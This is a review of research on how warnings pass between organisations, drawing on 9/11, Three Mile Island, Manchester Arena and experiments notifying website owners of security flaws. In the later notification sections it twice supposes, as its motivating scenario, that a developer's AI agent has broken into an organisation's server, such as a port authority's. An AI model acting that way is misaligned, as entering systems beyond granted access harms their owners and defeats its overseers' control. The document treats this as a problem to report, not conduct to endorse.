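About half of the earlier choices fitted the idea that people prefer go-betweens who are like themselves. Similarity reliably predicted whom people expected to use, but not whom they used once the fire came. In the same project, Nowell and colleagues report that the people most trusted as go-betweens often never took on the role. They regard this as a waste, since someone both sides trusted could have carried the messages.

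Faas and colleagues compare their results with two 2006 studies, one by Kapucu and one by Choi and Brower, which found that plans often differed from what happened. Choi and Brower found differences between the main contact that the official plan named for a given function and the person responders expected to approach. A plan can therefore fail to match its users' expectations before any emergency begins.

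One mundane reason is that the people one agency trusts may be unknown to the next, and agencies disagree more about whom to trust as more of them arrive. Another is that a fire chief may be everyone's preferred go-between but have no time for it, because she has houses to protect. A company that names its best incident engineer as its contact point would have the same problem, because during an incident that engineer would be busy stopping the damage and wouldn't answer a stranger's call.

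The existing local plans have large gaps. About a quarter of the 134 Forest Service districts in the project had no plan for managing communication between agencies during a fire. Nearly half had no plan for staying in touch if power and telephones failed. About one in five had no packet of local information ready for an incoming team, and roughly one in five of the existing packets lacked information about local officials, ranchers and businesses.

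### Radio traffic at the World Trade Center

Surveys rely on people's memories of an emergency, but radio transcripts exist for the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran the site, released them after a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. In *Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster*, Petrescu-Prahova and Butts (2008) analysed 17 transcripts containing 15,830 radio transmissions. Nine transcripts came from trained responders such as police, and eight came from other workers, including lift mechanics, railway staff and airport maintenance crews.

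The researchers worked out who spoke to whom from names, call signs and the order of the conversation, and recorded a tie wherever one person had addressed another at least once. They left out messages to whole groups, such as "all units", because they had no list of who was listening. A second person coded a sample and agreed with 190 of 200 judgments.

They then used two measures to look for coordinators. A person's *degree* is the number of people they communicate with. Their *betweenness* is how often they lie on the shortest path between two others, so someone with high betweenness is likely to relay information. They counted anyone in roughly the top tenth of their network on both measures as a coordinator. In one exchange, a central desk ordered the closure of all crossings into New York, and the Lincoln Tunnel desk called another unit to make sure it had heard. The unit may well have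 heard the original order already, so the call served as confirmation.

About 87% of the coordinators had no formal coordinating role. Yet people with such a role were almost three times as likely as others to become coordinators:

| | People | Became coordinators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal coordinating role | 97 | 24 | 24.7% |
| No such role | 1,885 | 161 | 8.5% |

The two results are compatible because so few people had a formal role. Even if all 97 of them had become coordinators, 88 of the 185 coordinators (48%) would still have been improvised. The researchers also identified formal roles by words such as "desk", "dispatch" and "command" in people's call signs, so a supervisor known on the radio only as John would count as improvised. The 87% figure is therefore weaker evidence against formal roles than it looks, and the threefold difference is a good argument for staffing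 them.

Petrescu-Prahova and Butts expected trained responders to rely more on formal coordinators than other groups did, but found no clear difference. Communication in both sets of networks depended on a few well-connected people, and having a formal coordinating role raised a person's chance of becoming one of them by about the same amount in each.

These conversations are mostly within organisations, since each channel belonged to a particular group. They show how colleagues reorganised under extreme pressure, which is easier than contacting strangers in another organisation. The researchers also had no transcripts from an ordinary day for comparison. They had no measure of performance either, so they couldn't tell from the network whether a busy coordinator had saved lives or slowed everyone down.

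### Shared command with and without relationships

Donald Moynihan's case studies go beyond communication to examine whether organisations worked together. For *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (2007), he coded official reviews, interviews and testimony on five emergencies in which responders used or tried to use the Incident Command System: two California wildfires, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the attack on the Pentagon in 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

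In Oklahoma City, the mayor, the police chief, the fire chief and the senior FBI agent met soon after the bombing to decide who would lead. They all already knew each other, and three of the four regularly played golf together. A director at the telephone company Southwestern Bell also knew the fire chief, and quickly asked what he needed. The company supplied 1,500 mobile phones and a site for the command post. Several of the local leaders had done a disaster exercise together the year before.

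In the Pentagon response, fire departments from Virginia and from Washington, D.C., both knew the command system. Both were asked to help and told to report to a set-up point near the building, and both came quickly. The Virginia crews reported there and joined the shared command, but the Washington crews did not stop at the set-up point and in effect ran their own operation. Moynihan thinks the most obvious explanation is that the Virginia departments had strong working relationships with the Arlington County department, which was in charge, and the Washington department did not.

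He describes this as close to a natural experiment, because the event, the instructions and the command system were the same for both groups. The comparison is good but small, and the groups also came from different jurisdictions. A big-city department may be less used to taking orders from a county. Still, the request reached Washington's firefighters and they acted on it within minutes. If a study had measured only whether the message got through, both groups would have counted as successes.

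Arlington County had helped set up a team for chemical and biological attacks, but then faced a fire and a collapsed building. The incident commander later said that the response had depended on relationships formed during that work. Joint planning can evidently be worth the time even if the plan is useless, though officials looking back on a successful response may tend to credit their relationships.

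The response to Hurricane Katrina went much worse. After FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, moved into the Department of Homeland Security, it lost its responsibility for preparedness and, with it, much of its regular contact with state officials. Experienced managers had also left. A follow-up workshop to a hurricane exercise was delayed until shortly before the storm because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Once the storm hit, senior Coast Guard officers refused to meet FEMA and state agencies to plan joint searches, and Louisiana's governor often took requests directly to the military commander instead of to the joint office.

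Weak relationships probably made this worse, but Katrina also covered a far larger area than the other cases, involved far more organisations and destroyed the means of communication. Moynihan treats the nature of the crisis as perhaps the strongest influence on whether the command system works. Comparing Katrina with Oklahoma City can't separate the effect of relationships from that of size.

The response to Katrina also had a large success that did not depend on the people involved knowing each other. Under an agreement made in advance, US states sent almost 50,000 National Guard troops and almost 20,000 civilians to the affected states. The agreement settled who would pay, and each state helped in the expectation that others would do the same for it. Moynihan contrasts this with federal agencies, which had little to gain from helping FEMA and sometimes had reason to protect themselves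 from blame. The agreement made helping worthwhile for the states, and it worked while personal and official relationships were failing elsewhere in the response.

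## What public inquiries found when warnings did not get through

A public inquiry can sometimes reveal a warning that somebody should have sent but didn't, which a network survey can't. Its investigators know how the event ended, so they can check the logs and recordings for missing messages.

Investigators examined failed warnings after the Three Mile Island accident, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Manchester Arena bombing. The warnings failed at different steps, although the organisations involved already had formal links. The reactor's operator held a licence from the agency it had to call, American air traffic controllers had a written procedure for getting military help, and Manchester's emergency services had a joint doctrine.

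### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors on Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out for more than two hours. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. They declared an emergency shortly before 7:00.

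Plant staff then telephoned the state authorities and the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The office's overnight contact point was an answering service whose staff knew nothing about reactors. The service took the call and tried the duty officer and the deputy director at home, but both were on their way to work. The NRC learned of the accident when the office opened at 7:45, and five minutes later its staff were talking to the control room.

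The NRC heard about the accident 225 minutes after it began. The plant took nearly three hours to declare an emergency, and getting through to the NRC took at most about 50 minutes. A perfect telephone line would therefore have cut the delay by little more than a fifth.

For a report to Congress, the NRC (1980) reviewed six investigations of the accident and listed the communication failures they found. The plant's first message to the state did not make the accident sound serious, which fits Dynes and Quarantelli's proposition that early messages understate the damage. Contact between NRC headquarters and the site was "totally inadequate". The plant had too few incoming lines and no switchboard operator available, while outsiders made uncoordinated demands for information from the control room. The counties received almost no official information from the state. The mayor of Harrisburg,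 the state capital, heard about the accident from a radio station in Boston.

The telephone company disputed part of this. Culkin (1979), an assistant vice president at AT&T, wrote to the federal communications regulator that he had no evidence of a fault in the island's service. Local exchanges carried normal loads until the Friday, two days into the accident, when a radio report of a possible evacuation pushed calls as high as 353% of normal. AT&T had a reason to defend its network, but the two accounts are compatible, because callers could find the plant's lines engaged even when the exchange was working normally. According to Culkin, the plant's switchboards served 145 telephones through 23 outside lines, only 17 of which could take incoming calls.

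By September 1980, the NRC had put a dedicated telephone in the control room of every operating reactor. Lifting the receiver rang a phone at NRC headquarters, where technically trained duty officers worked day and night. New rules required operators to report significant events promptly, and guidelines helped them decide which events to report. In the more serious cases, someone at the plant had to stay on the line until the NRC released them. The duty officer had several contacts at each agency that might need to know.

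A second dedicated system carried radiation readings. The NRC planned to use it for routine business too, so that staff would get used to it and notice any faults. Routine use tests a channel with little extra effort and keeps the people at each end in regular contact.

The NRC acknowledged that problems remained. Ordinary telephone lines would still have jammed if another accident had happened the next day. The dedicated lines had sometimes failed along with the commercial network, cutting off more than one site at once, and the NRC had no adequate backup. Information in the first few hours had not improved much, because a control room did not have enough people to deal with an accident and keep the NRC informed at the same time. Most of the improvements were to equipment and procedures, and "personnel problems received less attention".

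### The warnings of 11 September

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs civil air traffic control in the United States. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) guards the airspace, and on 11 September 2001 its north-eastern sector, NEADS, could call on two bases with two fighters ready at each. The final report of the 9/11 Commission describes how the FAA was supposed to ask for military help with a hijacking:

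1. The pilot alerts a controller by radio or with a special transponder code. (A transponder is the device that sends an aircraft's identity and altitude to radar.)
2. The controller tells a supervisor, and managers pass the news up to FAA headquarters.
3. The hijack coordinator at headquarters asks the Pentagon's command centre for an escort aircraft.
4. The command centre seeks approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense.
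5. The order travels down NORAD's chain of command to the fighters, which follow the aircraft from five miles behind.

The procedure was designed for a hijacking in which the aircraft stayed easy to identify, officials had time for every step, and the hijackers did not intend to crash. None of these conditions held that morning. The two agencies had not dealt with a hijacking together since 1993, according to *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, an earlier staff statement from the 9/11 Commission.

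The Commission's timings show how long the news took to travel from the controllers to NEADS:

| Flight | FAA staff suspected a hijacking | NEADS heard | Delay | Crash | Notice before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 13 min | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 10 min | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | By 9:21 | 9:34, only that it was missing | 13 min | 9:37 | None of a hijacking |
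| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 35 min | 10:03 | None |

On 11 September 2001, news of the suspected hijacking of American 11 reached FAA headquarters by 8:32, but nobody there called the Pentagon. At 8:34, managers at the Boston control centre stopped following the procedure and tried to contact the military themselves. They tried a base in Atlantic City, unaware that it no longer kept fighters on alert, and took almost four minutes to reach the Northeast Air Defense Sector. The person who answered asked whether this was real or an exercise. The call came nine minutes before the plane crashed, which was too little time. The fighters did not take off until 8:53, and the officer directing them did not know where to send them.

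The controller responsible for United 175 was also tracking American 11, and missed the first signs that hijackers had taken United 175. When a manager tried to report the United 175 hijacking to regional managers at about 8:55, they were discussing a hijacking, presumably that of American 11, and refused to be disturbed.

Controllers in Indianapolis lost American 77 from their radar at 8:56. They hadn't heard about the other hijackings and thought it had crashed, so at 9:08 they asked an air force rescue unit to look for it. The air force thus received a message about the flight half an hour before it hit the Pentagon, but the message reported a crash and didn't go to NEADS. NEADS found out by chance. Boston's military liaison suggested that it call the FAA's Washington centre to ask about American 11, which Boston wrongly believed was still flying, and a manager there mentioned that American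 77 was missing too.

**United 93** is the clearest case of a warning that never reached anyone with the authority to act. FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking by 9:34. Two minutes later, the Cleveland control centre asked the FAA's national command centre whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to contact a nearby base itself. The command centre replied that more senior people had to decide. At 9:49 it raised the request for fighters with headquarters again, and someone there answered that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never passed its information to the military. The aircraft crashed at 10:03, and Cleveland's military liaison called NEADS, the military's north-east air defence sector, at 10:07.

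The last delay was the longest. By then officials had known for half an hour that the country was under attack, but this did not speed up the warning while FAA staff waited for permission to send it.

The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each started a conference call before 9:30, but none of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the military before 10:00. An officer in the Pentagon's command centre checked the FAA's call only occasionally because he found little of value in it. On the Pentagon's own call, the chair asked the FAA for an update and got no answer because nobody had connected the FAA. Operators had trouble with equipment and with finding secure telephone numbers. The FAA representative who joined at 10:17, 48 minutes after the call began, had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers.

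One channel that worked well was a hotline from the tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport to the Secret Service, which protects the president and vice president. Dulles airport's controllers spotted an aircraft at 9:32, and at 9:33 the Reagan tower supervisor used the hotline to report that it was heading toward the Secret Service. Agents waited while the aircraft turned south, then ordered the vice president's evacuation when it circled back, about three minutes after the call. The warning had taken about a minute to reach the Secret Service, whereas Boston's managers had spent nearly four minutes finding a military unit that could help. This comparison slightly overstates the hotline's advantage, because by 9:33 nobody needed persuading that a stray aircraft was dangerous.

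However, only the people at each end of a hotline hear what is said on it. The Pentagon's command centre learned of United 93 from the White House at about 10:03, when the aircraft crashed. The White House had heard from the Secret Service, which had heard from its contacts at the FAA.

### The line the FAA built afterwards

The FAA's remedy was the Domestic Events Network, a telephone conference that is always open. Zinser (2006), then acting inspector general of the Department of Transportation, reviewed it in *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*. Air traffic control facilities now report a suspicious aircraft directly to the network, where NORAD, NEADS and the Department of Homeland Security are already listening. This removes most of the old chain of approvals and the need to work out whom to add to the call.

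The FAA's *Section 4. Supplemental Duties*, part of its instructions to staff, requires all the main en-route control centres to take part and states the principle as "a need to share versus a need to know". More than 100 agencies are now connected, according to Flying's *Security in the NAS*.

Zinser also found that four of the five old procedures for telling the military were still in force alongside the new one. This meant a controller could still follow the slow one. He recommended removing any procedures that conflicted or overlapped.

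The network had already carried a serious mistake in June 2004. An aircraft with a broken transponder was bringing the governor of Kentucky to Washington for Ronald Reagan's funeral. FAA staff reached the right people over the network, but with a false report that the transponder was working and only its altitude reading was missing. They then failed to recognise the aircraft on radar, and the authorities evacuated the Capitol. The FAA responded with refresher training on using the network and a stricter rule on transponders.

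### Manchester Arena

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert in Manchester. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, devoted its second volume to the emergency response. The city's police, fire and ambulance services already followed the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP), which Professional Security describes as a doctrine and a language for working on an incident together. The Incident Command System provides the same for American responders who have never met.

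It made little difference on the night. Jacques (2022), in *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*, lists twelve key failures. Several were failures to pass on information:

- The services did not gather at a single meeting point.
- Their control rooms had no shared radio channel, and nobody set one up during the response.
- The police officer in initial command declared Operation Plato, the national plan for a roaming armed attacker, without telling the other services.
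- Fire control staff did not pass important information to fire officers.

The failure to tell the other services about Operation Plato affected other decisions. Under that plan, commanders should divide the scene into zones by danger, so that unarmed responders know where they can work. The police did not consider zoning early on, and paramedics and firefighters did not know that the police were treating the scene as a possible gun attack. The fire service arrived too late to help carry out the injured, and the ambulance service sent too few paramedics into the foyer where the bomb had exploded.

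In Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022), Saunders describes how the number of tasks overwhelmed the police duty officer, which affected who received information and what other commanders decided. The duty officer also failed to declare a major incident, and other police commanders compounded the error. The North West Ambulance Service admitted that it had failed to share its own major incident declarations.

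One person answering every call can quickly become a bottleneck. In an invented example where each call takes two minutes, an officer who does nothing else can handle 30 calls an hour. If 40 calls arrive in that hour, ten are still waiting at the end of it, and handling them takes another 20 minutes. A warning can therefore arrive too late even when the line works and the officer is competent. In practice the officer would also have to command the police response between calls.

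Greater Manchester Police accepted the findings and admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the duty officer's load. Saunders found that, although the official threat level was very high, no one really thought an attack could happen to them. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Second Manchester Arena Inquiry report heavily criticises emergency services' response* (2022), he found it likely that the failings had prevented one victim from surviving and possible that the youngest victim would have lived with a better response.

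Parts of the response went well. Transport police already at the site ran straight to the injured, and armed officers arrived quickly enough to have stopped any gunmen. Saunders had no doubt that the response saved lives. The officers who did best depended least on messages from other services, because they could see the emergency for themselves or were following orders from their own service.

Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* describes the changes made since then. A dedicated radio channel connects the services and their control rooms at all hours. Under simpler rules, fire crews now go to a terrorist incident automatically. This is probably the stronger remedy, because crews no longer have to wait for a message from another service.

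The fire service also placed a liaison officer beside the police duty officer, but Professional Security reports that the liaison officer is there only during working hours and that an emergency telephone line covers the rest of the time. The bomb exploded in the evening. An attack at that hour would now depend on the telephone line and the radio channel, and the telephone helps only if someone has time to answer it. Russel said that many major incidents had since tested the changes, though this is the service's judgment of its own work.

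### A missing channel and one that fails

During the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had no telephone line staffed around the clock. Such a gap is fairly easy to find, by calling the number at three in the morning, and fairly easy to fix. Dedicated telephones later solved most of the problem of getting through, but they did not address the three-hour delay before the plant declared an emergency.

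On 11 September, the FAA had a procedure, a hijack coordinator and staff who liaised with the military, all of which would have passed a night-time test call. The procedure failed because it needed too many approvals, and people got round it by ignoring it, as Boston did, or by chance. Cleveland offered to ring a base about United 93 but did not have permission.

In Manchester, the control rooms had no shared radio channel, and the only contact point was one person with too much to do. Giving him another telephone might have made things worse. The conference calls of 11 September carried the same risk of overloading people, since each needed officials to join and keep listening. One witness described two of the calls as "competing venues" for making decisions.

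Someone checking whether a standing channel works therefore also needs to know how many people must agree before a warning goes out and what else the recipient will be doing when it arrives. An exercise under realistic pressure can reveal both, but Manchester's police had held exercises without acting on what they learned.

### The limits of inquiries

Inquiries work backwards from the disaster, so the important messages are much easier for them to spot than they were at the time. Some of the warnings that day were false alarms, and a faster channel would have carried those faster too. Boston correctly warned NEADS about American 11, but later wrongly reported that the aircraft was still in the air, and the military sent fighters after it. Boston also named Delta 1989 as a likely hijacking, and NEADS tracked that flight until it landed safely. At about 10:30 the vice president authorised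 fighters to shoot down an aircraft a few miles from the White House, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

Finding that a warning was not passed on also does not prove that it would have prevented the harm. If FAA headquarters had called the Pentagon about American 11 at 8:32, the request for fighters would still have needed approval, and the fighters would still have been searching for an aircraft without a transponder signal.

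Inquiries also depend on records, because organisations' own accounts can be wrong in their favour. In 2003, NORAD officials told the 9/11 Commission that they had learned of American 77's hijacking at 9:24 and United 93's at 9:16. This would have given the military 14 minutes to respond to the first and 47 to the second. The 9:24 error also appeared in the FAA's chronology, which stayed on its website until 2004. Zinser traced it to an executive who had misread a log entry about American 11, and found no evidence that FAA officials had knowingly lied. The Commission corrected both times using recordings and logs, although the FAA did not record any telephone lines at its Washington operations centre before the attacks. An inquiry with poorer records might have repeated the errors.

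The most serious limit of these findings is that public inquiries examine warnings that failed, not warnings that arrived on time. Suppose emergency services respond to 300 major incidents without a shared radio channel, and communication fails badly in three of them. Investigators study those three, find that the channel was missing each time, and recommend one. They may be right, but the other 297 responses also lacked the channel and had no such failure. To know whether the channel helps, investigators would also need the failure rate among services that have one. If that rate is also three in 300, the channel made no difference.

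Calls made through these remedies could supply some of the missing figures, including how often an ordinary warning gets through and how long it takes. The NRC's duty officers take calls about a broad range of events, and the FAA records its open line, though it was keeping the recordings for only six months when Zinser reviewed them.

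## Experiments in contacting strangers, and exercises with partners

An experiment can measure how often a warning to a stranger gets through, which an inquiry cannot. Computer security researchers can run such experiments because they often have the same warning for thousands of organisations. They scan the internet for websites with a particular flaw, try to tell the owners, and scan again later to see who has fixed it. Few owners have heard of the researchers, so nearly every message is a first contact.

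### How a notification experiment works

Researchers divide the flawed sites into groups at random. They contact each group through a different channel or with different wording, except for a control group, which they don't warn until the experiment is over. Because the groups are random, a large difference in repairs probably comes from whether or how the sites were warned. Otherwise, it might only reflect that well-run organisations publish better contact details.

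The control group matters because many owners repair a flaw without any warning, often through a routine update. If 25% of warned owners repair it and 23% of unwarned owners do too, the warning accounts for only two of the 25 percentage points.

Scans are also a better measure of repairs than replies are, because some owners fix a flaw without replying and others reply without fixing it. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reports sending 111,951 emails about faulty email settings to standard addresses and published security contacts. By the time the paper was submitted, these had brought 300 grateful replies, or about one for every 373 emails.

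*Hey, You Have a Problem*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes an experiment begun in January 2016 with 44,790 websites that had security flaws. Nearly all ran old versions of WordPress, a common program for building websites, and needed only an update. The other 925 had flaws in their own pages that the owners probably didn't know about. The researchers split the sites into five equal groups. They wrote to standard addresses such as security@ and info@ for the first group, and to the address in WHOIS, the public register of domain owners, for the second. They wrote to the hosting company for the third, and to coordinators, mostly national computer emergency response teams, for the fourth. The fifth was the control group.

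Each warning linked to a full report, so the researchers could see who opened it. People opened 2,064 of the 35,832 reports (5.8%). The researchers counted only these as received, a strict measure, because an owner can read an email without following the link. When an owner read a report, a repair followed about 40% of the time.

Multiplying the two figures gives a repair rate of about 2.3% for the warned sites. This is close to the difference the scans found after a month, when 25.5% of warned sites no longer had the flaw, compared with 22.9% of the control group.

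Getting owners to read the report was the larger problem. If everyone who opened a report had repaired the flaw, there would have been two and a half times as many of these repairs. If every owner had opened the report and 40% had still acted, there would have been 17 times as many. The second figure is too optimistic, since people who open a stranger's report are probably more willing to act than people who don't, but reaching more owners would still have achieved far more than persuading those already reached.

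Warnings helped more when owners had no other way to learn of the flaw. Among the 925 sites with flaws of their own, 12.6% of warned owners repaired them, compared with 2.2% of the control group. Part of this gap was luck, because nine of the warned sites used the same faulty component from an outside supplier, and all nine improved when the supplier fixed it.

### Going through a coordinator

Twenty national response teams covered about 90% of the sites in their group, which made writing to them look efficient. Eighteen of the teams reacted, but ten of those never opened a report. Stock and colleagues thought that half the teams had most likely forwarded nothing. The German team, which had dealt with the researchers' university before, seemed readier to pass warnings on.

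A closed community of security professionals called Ops-T did better, accounting for 36 of the 70 reports that people in the coordinator group opened about the site-specific flaws. The researchers noted that someone without access to that community could not have matched their results. Prior familiarity therefore seems to help when a coordinator decides whether to forward a warning, as it does between two responders at a fire.

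Coordinators also added delay. One national team sent out its notices on Mondays, so a warning that reached it on a Thursday waited four days. Among WordPress sites, 15% of those in the coordinator group were repaired within a day of someone first opening the report, compared with 21% to 22% of those whose owners the researchers had emailed directly. The researchers suspected that the coordinators had opened the reports first to check them. The coordinator group had done about as well as the others by the end of the month, so the delay is acceptable for an outdated website, but it is too long when an intruder is still inside a server.

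In the same year, *You've Got Vulnerability*, by Li, Durumeric and colleagues, compared direct emails with warnings sent through national response teams and the American team, US-CERT. The flaws they reported included industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. Emailing the WHOIS contacts directly, with the details in the message, worked best. Most of the people they contacted still did nothing, and repeat warnings led to no further repairs.

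### Letters, telephone calls and better addresses

Two years later, a team with several of the same researchers tried to find out where the emails were going. In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested six kinds of message on more than 24,000 sites, including a control group. Some sites had outdated WordPress software, and others had accidentally published their source code folders.

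In the first round, 85% of the emails to security@ addresses bounced, compared with 62% of those to info@, so the address that sounds most suitable for a security warning was the least likely to exist. One version of the email contained an image that loaded when someone opened the message. It loaded for 10% of the sites with Google mail and 37% of those with smaller providers. The gap was probably due to Google's spam filter catching many of the messages.

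The same image shows that, among 1,548 sites with exposed source code, at least 490 owners opened the email. Of those, 129 opened the report, and 96 of the 129 repaired the flaw. Another 87 owners, 24% of those who opened only the email, also repaired it. The repair rate in the control group was 13%, so a short message seems to have been enough for some owners.

Some people who read the email doubted it. In an anonymous survey, one owner wrote that they "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Fourteen of the 193 respondents said they did not know the sender or that it lacked an established reputation. Digitally signing the email did not help. Of the owners who received a signed email, 22.5% repaired the exposed source code, compared with 25.8% of those who received the same text unsigned. A signature can prove which address sent a message, but an American website owner may still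 not know what Saarland University is.

The researchers then tried other channels for sites whose owners had shown no sign of reading the emails. They drew a random sample of 970 of these sites and assigned each to one channel, but could contact only 364 because many sites listed no contact details for their assigned channel.

| Channel | Sites contacted | Someone opened the report | Repaired afterwards |
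|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 46 | 8 (17%) | 4 |
| Post | 67 | 10 (15%) | 6 |
| Social media | 91 | 12 (13%) | 4 |
| Form on the website | 69 | 8 (12%) | 5 |
| Email address on the website | 91 | 0 | 0 |

All this took about 60 hours, or just over an hour and a half for each report that someone opened. Stock and colleagues concluded that this took too much work for large campaigns, but a developer whose agent has broken into one port authority's server can easily spare an hour and a half. The numbers are too small to rank the channels above email, but they suggest that anyone who gets no answer by email should try another channel.

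German researchers had more success with letters than with email. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, looked up contact details by hand for 1,359 German operators whose websites were leaking information. They randomly assigned each operator to receive a letter, an email or nothing. After a month, 59.0% of the letter group had fixed every leak, compared with 40.0% of the email group and 4.3% of the control group. The 500 letters cost about €400.

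The table compares the three experiments, with the control group's repairs taken into account.

| Experiment and flaw | Warned | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues, 2016: old WordPress | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 points |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016: site-specific flaws | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 points |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018: old WordPress | 16.5% | 14.2% | 2.3 points |
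| Stock and colleagues, 2018: exposed source code | 24.1% | 13.0% | 11.1 points |
| Maass and colleagues: leaks, by email | 40.0% | 4.3% | 35.7 points |
| Maass and colleagues: leaks, by letter | 59.0% | 4.3% | 54.7 points |

Email worked far better in Germany than in the earlier campaigns. Good addresses are probably one reason, since only 1.7% of the emails bounced. German law requires website operators to publish a working postal address, which also made it easier to send letters. But the leaks were easy to fix, and the warnings came in the recipients' own language from a university that some of them knew, so the difference can't be attributed to good addresses alone.

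Among people known to have read the message, 90% of those sent a letter and 85% of those sent an email fixed the problem. The gap was 5 points in this group but 19 points overall, so letters probably did better mainly because people were more likely to notice them.

The letters and emails gave no telephone number, but nine recipients found one and called, often saying that they distrusted the message and wanted to check it another way. One went through the university's switchboard and several intermediaries before reaching the right researcher. A sender could save recipients hours by making this check easy, for example by warning its switchboard that such calls may come.

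Letters that described how an attacker could use the leak led to fewer repairs than letters that didn't (51.9% against 64.3%), while emails did about equally well with and without the description. Maass and colleagues could only guess at the reason, which may be that the description felt like the pressure fraudsters apply.

### Dutch and Belgian public bodies

Most of these experiments involved contacting website owners of every kind, including hobbyists. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2023) covered ministries, provinces, municipalities and banks, many of which had a published contact point for security reports. These organisations are more like the ones an AI developer might have to warn.

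The flaw let people forge email. Many organisations send email through servers they share with other customers of a web-hosting company. At some of these companies, any customer could send a message that appeared to come from another customer and passed the usual technical checks. In the Netherlands, the researchers found that they could send email in the name of six of the 12 ministries and about 114 of the 342 municipalities. Dutch rules required public bodies to secure their email, but the researchers knew of no such rule in Belgium.

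The researchers began with the hosting companies, which could have fixed the flaw for everybody. All but one declined or did not answer, and several replied that the system worked as designed. The researchers then tried the coordinators. The Dutch national response team confirmed the flaw but did not consider it a security problem and took no further action. The response team that serves Dutch municipalities promised to contact the affected ones, but three and a half months later it had emailed none of them. When the researchers directly contacted organisations that the national team covers, some thanked them and fixed the problem, so the team's decision not to act would have left these organisations without a warning they found useful.

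In the first direct round, the researchers sent 37 emails to Dutch municipalities and got replies covering 16 of them. They sent 48 emails to Belgian provinces and municipalities and got one reply in six months, which led to no action. When they telephoned a Belgian bank, reception passed them to the international fraud department and then to IT, where someone asked them to email the general address, but nobody had answered more than half a year later.

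The researchers partly credit Dutch policy for the difference. The Dutch national security centre had encouraged organisations to accept outside reports since 2013. The researchers were working in the Netherlands, and they acknowledge that a shared nationality may have helped. Belgian councils also had no obligation to fix this particular flaw.

A comparison within the Netherlands avoids some of these problems. An IT manager at one municipality noticed that TOPdesk, a software supplier to many public bodies, had the same weakness. When the researchers reported it, the company closed the ticket the next morning, marked "working as intended". In February 2023 the researchers emailed the 89 affected municipalities directly and tracked them for at least 90 days. They then used freedom of information requests to find out which had a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice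 of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. One municipality had since ceased to exist, and 44 of the remaining 88 had a policy.

Just under 40% of the municipalities with a policy solved the problem, against just under 30% of those without. Half of the reports to those with a policy were still both unanswered and unsolved after 90 days. (The other municipalities in that group either fixed the flaw or replied without fixing it.)

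In a group of 44, those percentages correspond to about 17 municipalities with a policy and 13 without, a difference of only four. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 11 points worse with a policy to 29 points better, so chance could explain it. Municipalities with a policy may also have more security staff, which would help even without a policy. The study is therefore weak evidence that a policy improves the response, though it does provide good evidence that having one doesn't guarantee a response.

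The contact points themselves suggest why a policy might do so little:

- One municipality's reporting page led to a form that no longer existed.
- Another required a login with a Dutch government identity, which shut out every foreigner.
- A third asked people to write to an address that could not receive email from outside the organisation.
- Some of the people named as contacts did not know that they were the contact.

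Organisations that had promised to answer by a deadline missed it more than half the time. Almost all the municipal policies followed a template from the shared response team, and van Hove and colleagues worry that adopting it can become a formality. They also found that security teams often did not know that nobody could reach them. A broken form produces no complaints, so an organisation can easily assume there is nothing to report.

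Some municipalities without a policy still fixed the flaw because a wary employee forwarded the email to the security officer. An organisation with a small budget may gain more from telling its receptionists and help desk where to send such messages than from adding another web page.

The researchers also sent 114 freedom of information requests, and every municipality replied within ten weeks. The same municipalities had often ignored the warnings, so most of them could deal with a stranger's message when they had a legal duty and an established procedure for answering it. Several also rechecked the original warning after the request arrived or after the national press covered the results.

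### Where the research stands

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews 15 large operations of this type. In most of the email campaigns, between about 2% and 30% of recipients repaired the flaw. These figures are hard to compare because they include repairs that owners would have made anyway. The review distinguishes telling a software maker about a new flaw from telling thousands of users about a known one, and finds good procedures only for the former. Warning an organisation that an AI agent has entered its server is more like telling users, because the recipient may have no procedure for outside reports.

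For large campaigns, Chen and van der Ham-de Vos advise against email and favour the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and sends reports to organisations that have signed up. In effect, this replaces first contact with a standing channel. The idea is sensible, but the only operation in their review that used Shadowserver had not yet reported how many recipients made repairs.

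An internet provider's warnings to its own customers also suggest that existing relationships help. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied what happened when the provider quarantined customers with a vulnerable device until they fixed it. According to the review, 87% of the quarantined customers fixed the problem, but so did 75% of those who only got an email, far above the usual rate for warnings from strangers. The customers knew the sender, and the provider had a current address for each of them. They were also households with a single device to fix, so the comparison with companies is loose.

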